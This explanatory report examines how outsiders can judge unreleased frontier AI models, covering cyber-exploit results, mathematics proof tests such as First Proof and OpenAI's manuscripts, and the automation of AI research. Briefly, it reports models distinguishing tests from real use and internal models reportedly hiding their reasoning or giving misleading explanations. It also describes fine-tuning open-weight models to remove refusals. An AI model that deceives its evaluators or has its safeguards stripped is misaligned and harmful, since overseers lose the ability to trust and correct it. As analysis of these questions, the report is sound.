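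In a reply to the essay, Fort answers his critics by citing a running count at the University of California, Berkeley, in which AISLE leads Anthropic in four of eight categories of discovered flaws. In late August 2026 AISLE announced six new flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, after Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems had reportedly found none. These results are impressive for AISLE, which sells its system. But they measure a company's models, harness, staff and spending together, so they can't show how Mythos compares with another model given the same help.

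### From finding a flaw to using it

None of these outside tests asked a model to build a working attack, known as an exploit, so they didn't test Anthropic's strongest claim. Carlini and colleagues report their largest gap between models on this task. On flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181. AISLE says it doesn't claim to match Mythos at building exploits.

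The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did have access to Claude Mythos Preview, and published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* in April 2026. The evaluation includes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The network also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI doesn't conclude that Mythos could break into a well-defended one.

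The following month AISI reported that a newer checkpoint had completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, which the first checkpoint never finished, in 3 of 10. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), this stronger checkpoint was the one that Glasswing members had received on 7 April, and some evaluations had used an earlier, internal one. AISI's first results therefore seem to describe a weaker model than the one Anthropic's partners were using. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, was probably wrong to conclude that Mythos had gained abilities in the month since its launch.

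The same confusion contributed to the dispute over whether Mythos was special. People who saw no difference between Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were often looking at results for the early checkpoint, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test exploits, and put the April checkpoint about seven months ahead of the trend (with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5). Some of the scores come from the developers. Mythos also led on two newer academic benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, according to Anthropic, which worked with their creators to test it.

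Epoch AI is less sure that Mythos was a large advance at finding flaws. In May 2026, reports of serious flaws from 21 notable organisations were 262% above their 2025 level, but Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, whose maintainers had already used other AI scanners, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. On present evidence, Mythos seems to have been well ahead at building exploits, but cheaper models in a good harness may have been able to match much of its success at finding flaws.

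### When the public version refuses

Outsiders could run these comparisons on GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. The public version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, so a low score on a similar test could reflect its safeguards rather than its ability. In 2025, Wallace and colleagues could use the ordinary o3 as their baseline for computer security because it refused only 0.7% of the time, but the public Astra would not work as such a baseline.

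Testers need to record refusals separately for this reason. Semgrep's scoring puts empty and refused replies in the same category. Three of DeepSeek R1's eight whole-file attempts on FreeBSD are in that category, and the published totals don't distinguish refusals from technical faults. Filters are even harder to account for if they weaken an answer without blocking it, because the customer sees only a poor reply.

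### What outsiders can do with open weights

An outsider can train a downloaded model to stop refusing requests, then run the test again. Wallace and colleagues reduced refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0% while preserving the model's general abilities, and other people had already published "uncensored" versions of several open models. An outsider can also fine-tune on the task itself, as Greenblatt and colleagues did, to see whether a few good examples produce a sudden improvement. There is no hidden filter between the tester and the model, and the files change only if the tester changes them, so anyone can repeat the work on the same files years later.

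A university group could remove gpt-oss's refusals fairly cheaply but would struggle to match OpenAI's specialised training. OpenAI kept its retrained versions private and described the training only in outline, to avoid helping attackers. It also used its own training software and some private data. The university group's best score would therefore be only a lower bound on what the model can do.

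## Does a correct proof from an unreleased model settle what the model can do?

A developer can keep a model private and still publish what it wrote. This helps outsiders more in mathematics than in most fields, because a competent reader can check a proof step by step without knowing who or what produced it. The reader still won't know how many attempts failed, how much the successful one cost or how much people helped.

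### The 2025 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives the world's strongest school pupils six problems, each worth seven points, over two days. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of that year's problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025), the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, used no tools and wrote its answers in ordinary prose. OpenAI published the proofs, but they had been graded by former medallists rather than the Olympiad's markers. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think got the same score with official certification.

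Several publicly available models did far worse on the same six problems in tests by MathArena, a project that evaluates models on new competition problems. The best of them, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored about 13 points, below the 19 needed for a bronze medal. The Olympiad's organisers said they could not validate the AI companies' methods, including how much computation they used, whether humans were involved and whether anyone could reproduce the results. They added that a correct proof is valid whether a student or a model produces it.

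The problems were new when the contest began, so the model can't have found the answers online. But only OpenAI could say whether the model had produced the proofs unaided and in the time allowed. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold* mentions hints that several copies of the model might have worked together, and lists questions from Gary Marcus that OpenAI had left unanswered, including how much each problem cost to solve. OpenAI had no plans to release the model in the following months, so nobody outside the company could repeat the test.

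### Ten unpublished lemmas

Models can train on decades of problems similar to those in the Olympiad. First Proof, a project started by eleven mathematicians, instead uses questions from mathematicians' unpublished research. Most are lemmas, intermediate results on the way to a larger theorem. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten questions in *First Proof* (2026), each of which they had already answered in about five pages or less. They posted the answers in encrypted form, gave everyone about a week to try the questions and then released the key.

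They took some care to keep the material away from AI developers. When they tested candidate questions on commercial models, they opted out of sharing their chats for training, although OpenAI would still keep the chats for 30 days and Google for three days. The answers had never appeared online or in a talk.

Groups with very different resources then worked on the same ten problems in the same week, which makes the batch a natural experiment. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports the results. The best public models had solved two problems in the organisers' own tests. Outside groups spent the week building harnesses in which several models checked each other's work, and solved one more. OpenAI appeared to have solved five, and Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, Aletheia, appeared to have solved six, though experts disagreed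 about one of Aletheia's proofs. Together, the two companies solved eight, at least in part.

Eight against three is a large gap, and a week of harness building had barely narrowed it. Scientific American offers three possible explanations: unreleased models, better internal harnesses, and undisclosed help from human mathematicians. Google said its process involved no human intervention. OpenAI's own account of its five proofs includes elements of all three explanations.

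### How OpenAI got its five proofs

OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that the company was still training the model it used. In the first weekend, the model solved problems 9 and 10. As training continued, it solved at least three more, including problem 6 and, two days later, problem 4. The five proofs therefore came from a series of checkpoints, and OpenAI doesn't say whether any single checkpoint could have solved all five problems.

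OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts. After experts commented on some of the proofs, the staff asked the model to expand or clarify parts of them. They also passed material back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for checking, formatting and style. For some problems, they picked the best of a few attempts.

First Proof's rules barred human mathematical input or prodding, and Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* calls OpenAI's prompting a clear breach, though the organisers didn't enforce any rules in this round. It is hard to judge how much the prompting mattered. The strategies came from the model, so OpenAI's staff may have supplied no mathematics of their own. But choosing which of several half-working ideas to keep pursuing is part of a researcher's job, and people made some of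 those choices for the model.

Selecting the best attempt also takes skill, and OpenAI got one selection wrong. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, first listed six proofs as probably correct and conceded that the method left "a lot to be desired". OpenAI withdrew its claim for problem 2 after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. The public models were much less reliable. They had produced confident proofs of all ten problems, of which two were correct.

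Outsiders could check the proofs, but only with considerable effort. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Scientific American that the models had also produced thousands of pages of garbage. The models would cite a known result as if it were stronger than it is, or make the crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation.

### The organisers run the second batch

In June 2026 First Proof ran the tests itself. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how each team handed over its software, which the organisers started on a rented machine with the ten new problems in a single file. Each system had 24 hours and one attempt, with no further interaction. The organisers then published the problems, proofs, logs, costs and harness code.

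The test was open only to models that any member of the public could use on 28 May. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that this rule excluded Aletheia and the full version of Claude Mythos. OpenAI was the only large company to enter. The other three systems were harnesses from academic groups.

Thirty specialists graded the proofs, most of them during a two-day meeting at Harvard. Each proof had two or three referees, who knew the systems only by code names. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. When referees were unsure whether an error was minor, the organisers asked if they would trust a specialist to fix it without seeing the correction themselves.

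| System | Main model | Problems passed | Total cost | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 | $531 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 | $960 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, no added harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 | $23 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 | $1,014 |

The first three systems used the same main model, so comparing them is a fairly clean test of the harness. UCLA's harness passed exactly the five problems that the model passed alone, at 41 times the cost. ProofCouncil passed two problems that the model alone had failed. It submitted nothing for problem 6 because OpenAI's servers kept returning errors, and the organisers think it would probably have passed that one too. Time-outs also corrupted some of Momus's runs. Several verdicts were close, and Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its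 hardest math test yet* gives ProofCouncil six or seven passes and ChatGPT four or five.

The referees' reports show how much checking a proof can involve. On problem 4, which no system solved, ChatGPT quoted a theorem practically the same as the problem and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author, which contains no such theorem. On problem 5, ChatGPT cited a real result but claimed it held everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere, an error a non-specialist could easily miss.

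A correct proof can also show less than it seems to. Problem 2 was a variant of a question about paper Möbius bands that Richard Schwartz had settled after working on it for about four years. Schwartz predicted that someone who knew his solution could solve the variant fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his published argument. In places they copied his terminology and labels, and two never cited his paper. Finding the right paper and adapting its proof is a useful skill, but these proofs are poor evidence that the systems could have come up with the argument themselves.

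### The third batch

First Proof tested five systems between 2 and 5 October 2026. This time the referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, with zero for no answer, so a wrong answer could score lower than no answer. A proof counted as correct at 0.5 or above. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, prompted once per problem, solved seven of the ten problems for $36. ProofCouncil, now built mainly on Astra, solved nine for $1,888. Each problem was solved by at least one system.

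The two further problems that ProofCouncil solved therefore cost about $1,850 more. That sum is trivial for a developer, but First Proof raises the concern that access to computing power could become a barrier to basic research in mathematics.

Another harness, MerLean, had the opposite effect. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) reports that MerLean also ran on Astra, together with GPT-6.1 Sol. It solved only four problems, *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports. Someone who had tested Astra only through MerLean would have badly underestimated it. With Siege, a set of instructions from Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 solved three problems, declined to answer five and got two wrong. Humanize, which used the downloadable model Kimi K3, solved none and cost about $2,000.

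First Proof says that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June. OpenAI's model did go from five to seven. ProofCouncil had six passes in June, so First Proof seems to be crediting it with the problem it lost to server errors.

### Why the batches can't be pooled

It is tempting to read the three batches as one record of progress, but the organisers changed almost everything between them.

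| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the systems | the participants | First Proof | First Proof |
| Models allowed | any, including unreleased ones | public models | public models |
| Longest human proof | about 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who judged | informal online discussion | 2 or 3 referees per proof | 2 or 3 referees per proof |
| What counted as solved | rough consensus | at most minor revisions | 0.5 or more, with negative scores possible |
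| Best single system | 6, one disputed | 6 | 9 |

The organisers also chose the problems differently. Public models had already solved two of February's ten in the preliminary tests. None of June's ten had fallen to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.7 in trial runs of up to 30 minutes. (The organisers didn't try GPT-5.5 Pro, because OpenAI didn't offer it with a guarantee that it would keep no data.)

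Ten problems is also a small sample. A system that can solve 60% of such problems will typically solve one or two more or fewer than six by chance, so the difference between ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's five and GPT-6 Astra's seven could be luck. Comparisons within a batch are safer because every system got the same problems and referees.

The later batches also can't explain February's gap between public and internal models, because the organisers no longer tested internal ones. Before the second batch, Abouzaid said First Proof would need to run any model that wasn't public, but it ended up accepting no such model. Kevin Barreto, a mathematician at Cambridge, told Castelvecchi he would have liked to see the companies' internal models tested.

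### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had neither released nor named. The manuscripts form 372 families, each with one main result and sometimes alternative proofs or consequences. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI claims a full solution for 63% of these and special cases for another 27%.

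One of the most striking claims concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians have tried to prove since the nineteenth century, is that all the zeros with real part between 0 and 1 lie on the centre line of that strip, where the real part is 1/2. The model produced a 199-page argument that no zero has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none in the strip could have a real part below 1/8, so the result would rule out zeros in a quarter of the strip. Mathematicians had previously ruled them out only in a thin, narrowing region. The number of primes below *x* would then differ from its predicted value by at most roughly *x*^(7/8), compared with roughly *x*^(1/2) under the full hypothesis.

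OpenAI disclosed more than it had in February. It said it had posed about 4,000 problems and that the average published result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Nearly every result came from one agent answering one prompt, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. OpenAI had used a large swarm of agents, and reportedly millions of dollars, to produce the solution it claimed in September to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

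The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that the zeta result and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture did not come from the standard procedure, and that people edited the zeta paper for readability. The average of three hours therefore does not show how many hours the most famous result took. Leech and colleagues assume it took far more than three.

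An independent panel of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computation behind such results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI gave an average figure for the computation but did not name the model. Leech and colleagues found prompts for ten results, along with compressed summaries of the model's attempts, but OpenAI published no prompts, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. In either case, outsiders can't see what the model received for the great majority of the results.

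### What Lean checks

A mathematician who uses Lean, a proof-checking language, first writes the statement with every definition spelled out. A person, a language model or a blind search then supplies the proof as a series of instructions. Lean expands these into elementary steps of logic, and a small core program, the kernel, checks every step in the same way whatever the source of the instructions. If the kernel accepts the proof, the statement follows from the definitions, the axioms and the library that the proof uses.

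Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, stress that formal verification doesn't establish whether the formal statement captures the intended problem, whether the result is new or how it was obtained. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. If the person translating it into Lean forgets the word "positive", then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ refutes the statement. Lean would correctly accept this refutation, even though it doesn't disprove Fermat's theorem.

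Someone therefore has to read the formal statement and the definitions behind it, which is usually far less work than reading the proof. For the 199-page zeta paper, the statement takes nine lines and uses the zeta function as Lean's standard library defines it. Leech and colleagues see little room for trickery there, and point to an outside replication of the check. This is about the strongest verification possible for a result from a private model.

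About 42% of the main results in the release came with a Lean proof. As of 10 October, Leech and colleagues knew of nobody who had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Some of the results also depend on each other. The paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions, relies on two other new and unconfirmed results in the release.

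On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after someone found a sign error, and it revised fourteen others, leaving 719, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. Readers had only had the papers for a day, so we can't infer from three withdrawals how many errors remain. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says that the advisory panel had confirmed the breakthroughs. But International Business Times reports that the panel had not endorsed them, which fits its role of advising OpenAI on how to publish.

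### Alpöge's results with Claude

Some results can be checked without Lean or a panel. Adamczewski and Bloom recount that in July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which he said he had discovered using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Roughly, the conjecture is that if a map built from polynomials passes a certain test at every point, another polynomial map can undo it. A reader can confirm a counterexample with ordinary algebra software by checking that the map passes the test and finding two different points that it sends to the same place.

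On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, also made with Claude. There is no such shortcut for checking a claim of this kind, so specialists have to read the argument, or Lean has to accept a proof of a statement they trust. Even full confirmation would leave open how much of the idea came from Alpöge and how much from Claude.

### What a valid proof leaves open

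*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) points out that claims about what AI can do in mathematics leave open which research tasks a tool can do, at what expense, with how much human supervision and at what rate of success. A correct proof shows which task was done, but not the expense, the supervision or the success rate.

| Result | Checkpoint | Human help | Failures | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
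| OpenAI, 2025 Olympiad | unnamed, unreleased | none, according to OpenAI | one problem unsolved, discarded attempts unknown | undisclosed |
| OpenAI, First Proof in February | several, during training | suggested retries, choice of attempts | weaker attempts left out | undisclosed |
| GPT-6 Astra, First Proof in October | public model | none, as the organisers ran it | all published | $36 |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | unnamed, unreleased | one prompt for nearly every result, according to OpenAI | about 4,000 problems posed | average only |

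Of the four tests, only the Astra test has information in every column, and only it could be set up again by an outsider. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted by Engadget, recommends treating OpenAI's claims about single prompts as unverified until the company releases the model and others can replicate the results.

His caution is reasonable for any single result, since a prompt can contain a decisive hint. But OpenAI's staff could hardly have supplied the key ideas for hundreds of manuscripts. These cover number theory, algebra, geometry and theoretical computer science, and mathematicians had failed to solve many of the problems for decades. If most of the proofs hold up, the model must have done most of the mathematics.

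The success rate is less clear. Dividing the 372 families by 4,000 problems gives about 9%, and counting only the claimed full solutions gives about 6%. But OpenAI published the results it considered significant, so the model may have solved other problems. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI's earlier announcement implied a rate of 45%, presumably on a different set of problems.

Failures also raise the cost of each success. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that three hours of ChatGPT Pro costs $100 to $1,000. If a failed problem cost as much as a successful one, OpenAI spent nearly eleven times that for each family it published, or about $1,100 to $11,000. That is still cheap for a research paper, but a mathematician with one problem to solve can expect to get nothing for the money nine times out of ten.

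A valid proof may not be new. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several of Paul Erdős's problems. One of them, number 397, had already appeared in China's 2012 selection test for the Olympiad, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*.

### Two hundred conjectures chosen at random

Adamczewski and Bloom describe announced solutions as "a numerator without a denominator", because developers publish the successes and outsiders don't know how many problems the models tried. Epoch AI's Erdős benchmark supplies a denominator of 68 hard problems. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) does the same for ordinary conjectures, the kind that mathematicians pose at the end of a paper.

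They collected conjectures from recent mathematics preprints and used language models to remove those already settled, which left 1,924. They then drew 200 papers at random and one conjecture from each. GPT-5.6 Sol tried all 200 conjectures, with access to the full paper and web search. A stronger version tried the ones still unresolved, using the notes from the first attempt, and GPT-6 Astra Pro tried those that remained after that. The models received no hints about particular problems.

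| Pass | Model | Conjectures tried | Proposed counterexamples | Proposed proofs | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 49 | 33 | $0.97 |
| 2 | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 15 | 11 | $0.41 |
| 3 | GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 6 | 11 | $1.71 |

The models proposed answers to 125 of the 200 conjectures. Fresh copies of the same models reviewed these answers and accepted about 105 of them (84%). Jenne and colleagues warn against treating either number as a count of solved problems, because no expert checked the proofs and a model may overlook the same mistakes it makes.

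Many of the answers were also less impressive than they sound. In the first two passes, about 60% of the counterexamples that survived review were off-the-shelf, meaning a specialist would try them first. Some exploited a carelessly worded conjecture, as in the Fermat example. One model refuted a conjecture in number theory with the trivial group, which has a single element, and another used a graph with a single point. The people who posed these conjectures had probably meant to exclude such cases. Nine of the proofs concerned conjectures that someone had already settled in a later preprint, though in three of those the model gave its own argument.

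In the third pass, by contrast, five of the six counterexamples required a non-obvious construction, in the reviewing model's judgement, and seven of the eleven proofs built on partial progress from earlier passes. Although only the hardest conjectures were left, Astra Pro proposed answers to 17 of the 92. Its 18% can't be compared with Sol's 41% on the full set, because Astra Pro started from the notes of two earlier attempts.

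The gap between roughly 60% here and 9% for OpenAI's unreleased model mostly reflects the choice of problems. OpenAI posed what Leech and colleagues call major open problems, while authors often publish conjectures without having tried very hard to prove them. Jenne and colleagues tested only public models, so their study can't show how an unreleased one would do on a random sample. But their collection grows every week and they published their prompts, so a developer could run a private model on 200 fresh conjectures and publish every answer, including the failures.

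## How far ahead are unreleased models, and who can tell?

The research version of Claude that Levent Alpöge used for his proof of the Riemann hypothesis isn't on sale. The communities behind Lean and its library, Mathlib, say they formally verified the proof, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). An unreleased model therefore seems to have helped with one of the hardest problems in mathematics. To learn how much better it is than the Claude models on sale, someone would have to try the same work with one of them, but the published proof would now give that model the answer.

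On 24 November 2026, four days after Alpöge's announcement, the news site Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more capable than their public ones. Axios cited more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal discussions but didn't name the employees, as IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* notes. With that many sources, the claim is unlikely to be one person's exaggeration. But some of them want their employers to stop training new models, which gives them a reason to stress how powerful the unreleased models are.

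Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026) quotes the companies' replies, which are about safety. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model secret doesn't make it safe, and OpenAI's said that new safety requirements could slow releases. Neither disputed that stronger models exist, but their replies don't help an outsider judge how much stronger those models are.

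The size of the lead also depends on which public models the sources had in mind. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra a week before the Axios report. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Anyone who spoke to Axios before that release may have been describing a lead over public models that had shrunk by the time the article appeared. Some unreleased models may not be ahead at all. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns and then released GPT-6.2 Astra, which has probably overtaken it.

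Developers can also misjudge their own models. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Axios's sources said some internal models hide their reasoning or give misleading explanations, which would make misjudgments harder to catch.

### Anthropic's Models 2, 3 and 4

The best outside evidence on the lead comes from METR, which examined internal data at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. METR learned of three unreleased models that it calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training them in July, in August to September, and in September to October. (METR also lists an unreleased model from 2022, so holding models back isn't new.)

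METR compared the models on the AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. It estimated that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure in the technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 had been 1.7. METR said its estimate was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

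The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small compared with the uncertainty, but the unreleased models also affect the shape of the trend. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with progress otherwise continuing at its old pace, can explain the public models' recent scores. He argues that the internal models' scores rule this explanation out. If he's right, outsiders who see only public models could have misread the trend.

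Faster progress makes any delay before release matter more. Suppose that the best model on sale finished training three months before the best internal one. At 1.9 times the former pace, those three months contain

$$3 \times 1.9 = 5.7$$

months of progress at the old rate. A developer could therefore release its models as promptly as ever and still have a growing lead over its own customers.

METR is cautious about the 1.9 figure. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate how much more useful the models have become. The pace between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow. Nobody outside Anthropic can run Models 2 to 4 on other tasks to test whether the index overstates the gain.

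### How long public models took to catch up

An unreleased model's lead is easier to measure in hindsight, by counting the months from when its developer first showed a result to when a model on sale to the public matched it.

| Result | First shown | Public match | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | Gemini 3 Pro, 75%, November 2025 | about 11 months |
| o3-preview, 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 90.5%, December 2025 | about 12 months |
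| o3, over 25% on FrontierMath | December 2024 | GPT-5, 29%, by October 2025 | at most 10 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 181 working Firefox exploits | April 2026 | none known | |
| OpenAI's claimed Navier–Stokes solution | September 2026 | none known | |
| OpenAI's 372 families of mathematical results | October 2026 | none known | |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude | November 2026 | none known | |

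A lag of about a year probably overstates how far ahead o3-preview was as a model. All three completed rows come from a single demonstration by one company. That demonstration used far more computation than customers could buy, and part of the year was spent making the same performance cheap enough to sell.

The four open rows in the table may never be settled conclusively. If a public model produces one of the proofs next year, it may have had access to the published proof. The table omits the 2025 Olympiad and the first round of First Proof for this reason, as their solutions became public within days. For the Firefox exploits, a public model might be able to match the result but refuse to do so.

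Epoch AI's estimates for computer security suggest that Mythos Preview was about four months ahead of GPT-5.5, which customers could use by May 2026. That lead is shorter than those in the o3 rows, although the true gap could be much smaller or larger.

In an analysis for Epoch AI, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) also estimated a gap of four months, but between models that anyone can download and the best models that developers keep on their own servers. Epoch AI needs benchmark scores to place a model on its scale, so it can't include models that developers keep entirely secret. If the best secret model is *L* months ahead of the best known closed one, downloadable models are about 4 + *L* months behind the real frontier, and the estimate provides no information about *L*.

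### The share of research that Claude "leads"

Some abilities leave no proof or exploit for outsiders to inspect. The most important is probably the ability to do AI research, because a developer whose models speed up its research can build the next models sooner. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues listed this as one way progress could accelerate dramatically by 2030. Most of the evidence on whether this has begun comes from inside the companies.

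In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development is automated. It estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the work as of August, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervise the work in this category. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to rate the work.

A model that judges the work of a closely related model may be too generous to it. If the same judge applied the same standard in both months, the February figure limits how much this can explain, because people led nearly all the work then and the judge wrongly credited Claude with less than 1% of it. But August probably had far more borderline cases, in which Claude did most of a task and a person made the important decisions, and leniency on those cases could still inflate the 26%.

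The percentage also depends on how Anthropic divides and weights the work. Suppose a research project consists of 26 routine experiments, all run by AI, and one difficult decision, made by a person, about which idea to pursue. Counting every task equally would make the project 96% automated. An outsider would need the underlying records to know how much this affects the index.

Anthropic's staff told METR in interviews that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and has made few fully autonomous contributions so far. Even so, METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though it considers this figure very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration.

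Employees' own estimates are much higher. In informal polls, those using the most capable internal model said that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR regards these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort and because one person's productivity isn't the company's pace. The two can differ greatly. If a fraction *f* of the work goes 12 times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole goes faster by a factor of

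$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/12}.$$

With *f* at 55%, this comes to about 2. So employees could be right about the work they do with the model even if the company as a whole moves only twice as fast, perhaps because it must wait for training runs to finish.

METR had already criticised Anthropic's use of such surveys in May 2026, when it reviewed the section on automated research in the company's February risk report (METR, 2026). It judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. It objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and pointed to its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before automating all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the February report relied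 substantially on evidence the public couldn't see, including internal tests of research ability.

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic might have been expected to exaggerate, since investors and customers like to hear that a company is ahead. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. METR's later estimate of 1.9 times is consistent with that, but so is any figure of 1.5 or higher.

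*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, by forecastingaifutures, reports that Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Claude Mythos Preview to human research but wouldn't share the details. This is plausible for a model from early 2026, when, by Anthropic's later count, Claude led hardly any of the research. Outsiders can see from the scores that Mythos was a large advance, but they can't tell which researchers or tools produced it.

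### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and still set the research priorities. The company's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

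People had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours, Help Net Security reported that month. This is consistent with OpenAI's definition of an intern, which allows for human direction, and a human intern would need help too. But a system that needs two corrections to finish a task is less useful than one that finishes alone, and a count of successful tasks doesn't show the difference. OpenAI also set the definition, chose the tasks and measured the result.

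Kirgis and colleagues (2026) ran one of the few outside tests of research ability, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. In both cases tested, the agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the question rejected the result. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found a similar outcome.

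Two cases can't establish how often agents fail, and the original authors may have favoured approaches like their own. The result is still informative because the agents were able to run the experiments but produced research that specialists didn't accept. If they had been unable to run the experiments, a better harness might have been enough to fix the problem.

This test does not refute OpenAI's claim. OpenAI's intern handles well-defined tasks, while Kirgis and colleagues left the agents to decide what would count as a good answer to an open question. Their test also used Opus 4.8, which is older than the models Anthropic and OpenAI were using internally by September, so the failures are only weak evidence about those newer models.

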